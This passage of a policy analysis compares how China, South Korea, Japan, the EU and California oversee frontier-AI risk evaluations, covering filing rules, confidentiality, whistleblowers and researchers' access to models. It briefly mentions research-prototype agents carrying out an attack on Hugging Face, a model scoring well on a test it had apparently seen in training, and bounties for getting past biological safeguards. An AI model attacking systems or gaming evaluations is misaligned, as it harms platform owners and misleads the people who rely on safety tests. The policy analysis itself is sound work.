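The Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. The total covers services, many of them small or specialised, so it is a poor guide to how many frontier models officials have examined.

The announcements list only the services that passed, not how many failed, withdrew or changed their model to pass, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. The Financial Times's account suggests that at least some did fail, withdraw or change their model. The assessment reports are not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials ever questioned a company about a dangerous capability.

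There is more evidence of action against services that skipped the procedure. In 2024, a district cyberspace office in Chongqing gave a company an official warning for offering the public a ChatGPT-based service without the assessment and filing. In the first stage of a 2025 national campaign against AI misuse, the authorities reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and mini-programs. The campaign also covered matters such as face-swapping tools and missing labels, so the total is weak evidence of how strictly officials enforce the filing rules.

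Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts that China can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped to draft the standard, so they had a say in its requirements.

### South Korea's safety duty

South Korea's law is closer to the European and American ones because it is based on the size of the model and the severity of the risk. It took effect on 22 January 2026. In *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, Jie (2026) reports officials' claim that no other country had put safety duties for frontier AI into law. The claim is true only of individual countries, since the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and California's since 1 January 2026.

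Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, sets out Article 32 of the Act in English. A company whose AI system exceeds the compute threshold must do three things:

- identify, assess and reduce risks "throughout the entire AI lifecycle";
- set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents;
- submit the results of both to the Minister of Science and ICT.

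The presidential decree that implements the Act adds two conditions to the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the duty applies only to systems that meet all three. The system must use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be capable of broad and significant effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Model A is too small for the duty, and the developer of Model B could still argue that its model was no longer state of the art. The added conditions are a little surprising, because Article 32 leaves only the compute standard to the decree, and they make the duty narrower than it seems in the Act.

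The Act also lacks a way to settle such an argument early. Article 33 lets a company ask the ministry to confirm whether its system counts as "high-impact" AI, a separate category for uses such as hiring and medical devices, but Article 32 has no such procedure. Unlike the EU's rules, Article 32 also does not require a developer to notify the ministry that a model has crossed the threshold.

Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, wrote that no Korean model had reached 10^26 FLOP and that only a few American ones probably had. He cited estimates of 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The duty therefore falls mainly on foreign companies. Those above certain limits, such as a million Korean users or 1 trillion won in annual turnover, must appoint a representative in Korea, who submits the safety results for them.

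### What a developer has to submit, and when

Article 32 leaves the filing's deadline and required contents to a notice from the ministry. The September 2025 draft of that notice covered risk identification, assessment and mitigation, incident handling, and reporting deadlines, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect. That day the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, sent the ministry comments on the draft and asked for a postponement until the government had finished revising the Act. The group has an interest in delay, but its request is reasonable if the duty itself may change. In the meantime, a developer that had submitted nothing could say it had missed no deadline, and the ministry would struggle to show otherwise.

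The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to deal with the law before they launch a product in Korea. That is sensible advice, but Article 32 does not require the ministry to receive or approve the results before a model is released.

### Investigations, orders and fines

Article 40 of the Act covers investigations and Article 43 covers fines, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation. If the ministry suspects that a developer has neglected its safety duties, it can demand documents and send officials to inspect the company's premises. It can then order the company to correct the problem or suspend the activity, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* also notes.

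The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. California's maximum for one violation of SB 53 is 50 times as much, and a company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $20,000 about every 16 seconds. Under Article 43, the ministry can fine a company over a breach of Article 32 only after it has investigated, found a breach and issued an order that the company then disobeys. The ministry can fine a foreign developer for failing to appoint a representative without first issuing an order, which makes that duty easier to enforce than the safety duty.

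A suspension order would hurt a large company much more than the fine. Few companies would openly defy one in a country where they want to keep doing business, even though the legal penalty for defiance is so low.

In December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary halt to fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The grace period lasts at least a year, until 22 January 2027 or later. During that period the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. If the ministry has kept to this policy, it has issued no fines to date because of the grace period.

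Outsiders would find it hard to check much else, because Article 32 does not require the ministry to publish the results it receives or name the companies that sent them. There appears to be no public count of submissions, investigations or orders under the article. So few models are above the threshold that even full compliance would produce only a handful of submissions.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, which analysed the draft decree, argues that the government put industrial promotion so far ahead of regulation that the regulatory parts of the law are largely symbolic. That has been a fair criticism for frontier models so far, but it may become less so if the ministry finalises the notice and ends the grace period. The ministry did resist a National Assembly member's proposal to delay the law by three years. But the changes due in July 2026 covered other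 matters, such as wider access to AI for disadvantaged groups and public purchasing of AI products, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

### Japan's request for cooperation

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not require developers to file anything. Article 7 obliges businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures. Under Article 16, the government studies AI trends and cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and can respond with guidance, advice and information. The Act has no penalty clause, so a company that ignored the advice could not be fined under it, and there are no binding orders under it either. Park describes the Act as a "soft law" approach. The government may receive test results informally, but the Act does not require it to disclose that.

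### What filing before release changes

Chinese officials who find a company's testing inadequate can withhold the filing number without proving in court that the model is dangerous. The company then loses time and customers every week until it satisfies them. In South Korea, the model may already be on sale when the ministry starts to investigate. The European Commission is in a similar position when it receives a Model Report on release day, although it can order stronger measures and impose far larger fines than the ministry can.

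The same leverage makes a filing system easy to abuse. A regulator that need not explain a refusal can use the procedure to control political speech, and much of the Chinese question bank exists for that purpose. Companies also learn to prepare for the regulator's questions, which makes the questions a poor test of what a model can do. To get the leverage without these problems, a democratic country could publish the grounds for refusal, give the regulator a deadline and let the company appeal.

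A requirement to file before release also does not cover models that a company never releases. The research prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack would not have needed a Chinese filing, because it was not a public service. South Korea's duty might apply to such a model if it met the three conditions and fell within Korean jurisdiction, since Article 32 covers the whole life cycle and does not mention release. The ministry could strengthen that reading by using its notice to require results from training and internal use.

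## What researchers, civil society and the public can see

People who work for neither a developer nor a regulator usually see a risk evaluation only after the developer has edited it, partly because of confidentiality rules and partly because they have very few rights to ask for more.

### One test result on its way to the public

OpenAI published a fair amount about its browser test of GPT-6 Astra, so readers can see what information is left out at each stage. Any Model Report on Astra would be confidential, so for that stage the table shows what the Code of Practice requires.

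| Version | Who can read it | What it contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal records | OpenAI | All the transcripts, the working attack, the browser's name | Nothing |
| Model Report | The AI Office | Method, results, at least five random samples, and any transcript that materially affected the analysis | Most of the other transcripts |
| System card | Everyone | The 29 hours and 12 hours, the model's settings, the weakness of the first browser build | The browser's name, the attack and the transcripts |
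| Shortest lawful report under SB 53 | Everyone | A summary of the assessment and its result | Probably most of the method |

A shorter summary could easily have omitted the detail about the first browser build. But the system card is not enough for an outside researcher to repeat the test, which requires both knowing which browser was used and having access to a version of Astra that will attempt the attack.

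OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the browser's name, because criminals could have looked for the same flaw. That reason weakens once the browser's maker has fixed the flaw and users have updated. Even then, neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a company to publish the missing detail.

### Confidentiality in the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential. *Recital 167* lists the interests this protects, including trade secrets, public security and the effective implementation of the Act. Officials could therefore publish a general finding about a model, but they would have to be careful with the evidence behind it.

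EU residents can request documents from the Commission under its general transparency rules. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing them. It would probably withhold most of a Model Report from a journalist who asked for one.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators face a high threshold while a company can often obstruct access just by asserting confidentiality. This criticism applies less to the AI Office, now that it can fine a company for an incomplete answer, than to the public, who can hardly contest a claim of secrecy about a document they have never seen.

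Measure 10.2 of the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must describe the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards, and they need not publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

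Publishing a summary helps to assess the risks because outside researchers often find problems that companies and officials miss, though a company could argue that the AI Office can assess them without one. The company decides first whether to publish, and the Code does not require it to explain what it removed. SB 53 imposes a firmer duty to publish, so Europeans may learn more about an American model from a report written for California than from one published under the Code.

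Experience with another publication duty in the AI Act is not encouraging. Providers must publish summaries of their training data, using the Commission's template. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries to review as of March 2026, mostly from open-source developers. They judged four adequate and the fifth, for Microsoft's Phi model, inadequate. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The Commission could not fine anyone for another five months, and some older models had until August 2027 to comply. Still, small teams had written adequate summaries, so the task cannot have been very difficult.

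### Redactions and public records in California

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted version for five years but does not automatically have to give it to the state.

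The duty to explain applies only to redactions. A company would have to give a reason for blacking out the name of a browser in a detailed report, but not for writing only two vague paragraphs. The rule therefore works better for safety frameworks, which must cover ten matters, than for transparency reports, which only have to summarise the assessments.

Californians can normally request state records under the Public Records Act. The California Legislature exempted critical safety incident reports, summaries of internal-use assessments, and reports from covered employees, reasoning that their release could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This reasoning is plausible for a report on a flaw that still exists, but the exemption has no end date and does not distinguish technical details from the fact that a company filed a document.

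From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from covered employees. Both annual reports go to the Legislature and the Governor. There is no such report on the internal-use summaries, so the public may not even learn how many companies filed one.

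Incidents will be difficult to anonymise because there are so few large frontier developers. Most readers would recognise OpenAI in a sentence about agents that attacked a platform for AI models in July 2026, so Cal OES may publish little more than totals. Even then, a first report that covered all of 2026 and counted no incidents would strongly suggest that OpenAI had not reported the Hugging Face attack to Cal OES as a critical safety incident.

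### Who can file a complaint

Article 85 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, lets any person or organisation complain about an infringement to the "relevant market surveillance authority". Those authorities supervise AI systems, such as a finished chatbot. The Commission supervises the duties on general-purpose models, although the wording of Article 85 seems to cover the whole Act.

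Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but only for complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission expressly excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties to document and evaluate models.

Complaints about these duties go through a separate channel. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) limits it to downstream providers, who build AI systems on general-purpose models. Article 89 likewise gives only these providers a right to complain. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89*, the complaint must name a contact point at the model's provider, describe the facts and explain which provisions the provider infringed.

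Downstream companies are poorly placed to police risk evaluations. They know whether a model's documentation is good enough to build on, but they have no special knowledge of how the developer tested the model for biological risks. They also depend on the developer for access, and they cannot complain anonymously.

A civil society group that thinks a company skipped its cyber tests has no formal right to complain to the AI Office. It could still write to the Office, try to interest members of the scientific panel, or publish its evidence, as the Midas Project did in California. It might also gain the right to complain as a downstream provider by offering its own chatbot built on the model, since the Act's definition of a provider includes those who supply a system free of charge. The complaint template requires complainants to explain why they qualify, so the Commission could reject a complaint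 based on a chatbot that existed only for this purpose.

The exclusion of civil society is hard to justify. The Commission could allow public complaints without having to investigate every one, and could discard weak ones quickly. People who came forward would also need protection. On 19 November 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information, in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. The draft procedures were for AI systems, however, so accepting this request would not directly help someone with evidence about a model.

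In California, anyone can report a critical safety incident to Cal OES or send evidence to the attorney general, though neither office has to follow up.

### Employees who report problems

Employees can know about a skipped test or a misleading report long before anyone outside does. In late November 2025, the European Commission launched a whistleblower tool for people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it. They can stay anonymous while answering officials' questions through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*.

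Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. It is doubtful that the law covers staff outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can send evidence to EU regulators, but if her employer fired her for it, she would probably have to rely on California law.

SB 53 has its own protections, but only for a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not retaliate against such an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The employee must have reasonable cause for the belief and must report to one of the following:

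- the attorney general or a federal authority;
- a manager with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

This list does not include journalists, outside evaluators or even Cal OES. SB 53's new protection therefore does not appear to cover the contact with outside evaluators that two former OpenAI employees believed got them fired.

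Employees who do qualify have fairly strong protection. Once an employee shows that the report probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can award legal fees. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and share the reports with directors every quarter, withholding each report from any director accused in it.

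*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The criticism of eligibility is sound, although "illusion" is too strong a word for the protection that covered employees get. Suppose a product engineer whose job does not involve safety incidents finds that someone switched off a monitoring system. If the company promised that monitoring in its framework, she may have evidence of a violation of SB 53, and California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported it to the authorities. If it did not, the company may have broken no law, and she would have much less protection. A safety engineer with the same evidence of a catastrophic danger would be covered in both cases.

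The Legislature could close this gap by protecting any employee or contractor who reports such a danger. Companies might worry about reports from people who misunderstand what they saw, but the requirement of reasonable cause already deals with much of that problem.

### What platform researchers get and AI researchers do not

Article 40 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives researchers access to internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The procedure works as follows:

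1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, rather than to the platform.
2. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed the funding, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge.
3. If the project concerns systemic risks in the EU or measures against them, the regulator sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.
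4. The platform has 15 days to object that it lacks the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative.
5. The regulator decides.

The platform can therefore raise trade secrets as a problem but can't use them as a veto.

None of the AI laws in the EU, the American states, China or South Korea discussed here appears to give researchers a similar right of access to risk evaluations. Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model, but they work on the Commission's questions. If an AI service became a designated search engine or platform, researchers could request data about its risks under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. This would be an indirect way to get a model's test records, and it would not work for an unreleased model.

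The closest equivalent is the free model access that signatories to the Code commit to giving selected independent evaluators after release, including access to the model's written reasoning where available. Signatories must publish their selection criteria, but they choose the evaluators themselves. The evaluators get access to the model but not to the company's test records, so they could discover that a model is dangerous but not whether the company already knew.

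SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, if the Legislature funds it. Researchers could use it to test large open-weight models without asking a developer for access, although the most capable models are usually closed.

### Account bans, lawsuits and safe harbours

A researcher who tests whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to send it requests that look like an attacker's. Companies' terms of use usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and their monitoring may not distinguish researchers from attackers. The company can suspend the researcher's account, which could end the project halfway through and stop any other work that depends on the account.

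Lawsuits seem less likely than suspensions, but the possibility can discourage people who have no legal department. A company could sue for breach of contract, or under US laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. The Supreme Court narrowed the computer access law in 2021, but in 2024 the US government declined to create a copyright exemption for generative AI research, partly because the researchers' main obstacle was companies' control over accounts rather than copyright law.

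The best-known proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which Shayne Longpre and colleagues published in March 2024, addresses both risks. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows rules on disclosing flaws. They could also let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, so that companies need not rely on monitoring software to infer a user's intentions.

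The EU's Code adopts part of this idea. Signatories may not retaliate legally or technically against independent external evaluators over their tests or publications, which should rule out a punitive account ban. The evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which may delay publication by no more than 30 business days unless exceptional circumstances require longer.

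The clause also forbids companies to train on the evaluators' tests without permission. Otherwise a company could train its next model to pass a particular test without making the model safer. The protection's main limit is that it appears in the measure on selected evaluators, so a doctoral student who tests a model through an ordinary account might have to argue that the clause covers her too.

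Company programmes offer less than a general safe harbour. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, but it protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it. OpenAI's "Daybreak Blue" access is for defensive security work, not for checking OpenAI's evaluations. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for getting past the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings. Such secrecy may be sensible for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, but it means participants could not use the programme to inform the public.

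### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the latest edition of an academic index first published in October 2023. For the first edition, researchers scored ten companies on 100 indicators using public information and let the companies contest the scores. For the second, in May 2024, 14 companies submitted their own reports, and some disclosed new information in them.

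Companies' average score on the transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall probably overstates how much more secretive companies became, because the 2025 edition changed some indicators and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. The index also covers much besides risk evaluations, including training data and the effects of a model after release, so a company could publish excellent cyber tests and still score badly because it disclosed nothing about its data.

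The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more relevant to risk evaluations. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They relied mostly on public evidence and also used survey answers, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
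|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies got their best grades for information sharing, so the reviewers rated their public disclosure of safety practices above the practices themselves. Of the eight companies also graded in the winter edition, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen, and only Meta had risen.

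These grades depend heavily on what a company makes public. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so their low grades may partly reflect missing information. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. The grades also reflect the reviewers' judgement and come from a campaigning institute, as with the December 2025 edition.

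For example, the index gave Mistral an F for risk assessment. Mistral has signed the whole Code, so if it has a model with systemic risk on the EU market, the AI Office should have a detailed Model Report on it. The public cannot tell, from the index or otherwise, whether that report is thorough or whether Mistral did little testing.

### Secrecy or access in tiers

There is a strong security case for keeping a small part of an evaluation secret. Attack code for an unpatched flaw should stay secret, and so should laboratory instructions that a model produced in a biology test. Test questions also need some protection, because a model that has seen them in training can get a high score without the ability they were meant to measure. OpenAI suspected this about Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench.

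The trade-secret case for secrecy is weaker. Competitors would like to know how a company built its model, but outsiders rarely need the architecture to judge whether a test was sound. They need to know how many attempts the testers made, which safeguards were on and how the testers scored the answers. A competitor would learn a little from those facts, but probably not enough to justify withholding them from everyone.

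Tiered access would fit these differences better than one rule for the whole document. The public could see the method, the scores and an explanation of each omission. Vetted researchers could read transcripts and test questions in a secure facility, and regulators could demand everything. Researchers reading a few hundred transcripts would probably catch rare faults that officials would miss in the five samples the Code guarantees.

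Vetting requires a regulator to check applicants and their security. Some researchers could leak material, and a strict process could favour well-funded universities over small watchdogs. Vetting can also take a long time to set up. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but the detailed rules for vetted access took effect only on 29 October 2025. By the end of a similar delay, most of today's frontier models would be out of date.

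The AI Office could start with a narrower scheme that covers only transcripts from models already on the market, which would avoid the hardest disputes about unreleased models. Researchers would apply to the Office, and a company that objected would have to offer an alternative, as platforms already do. But a voluntary scheme would mostly attract companies that already disclose a lot, so getting access to other companies' records would probably require a change to the AI Act.
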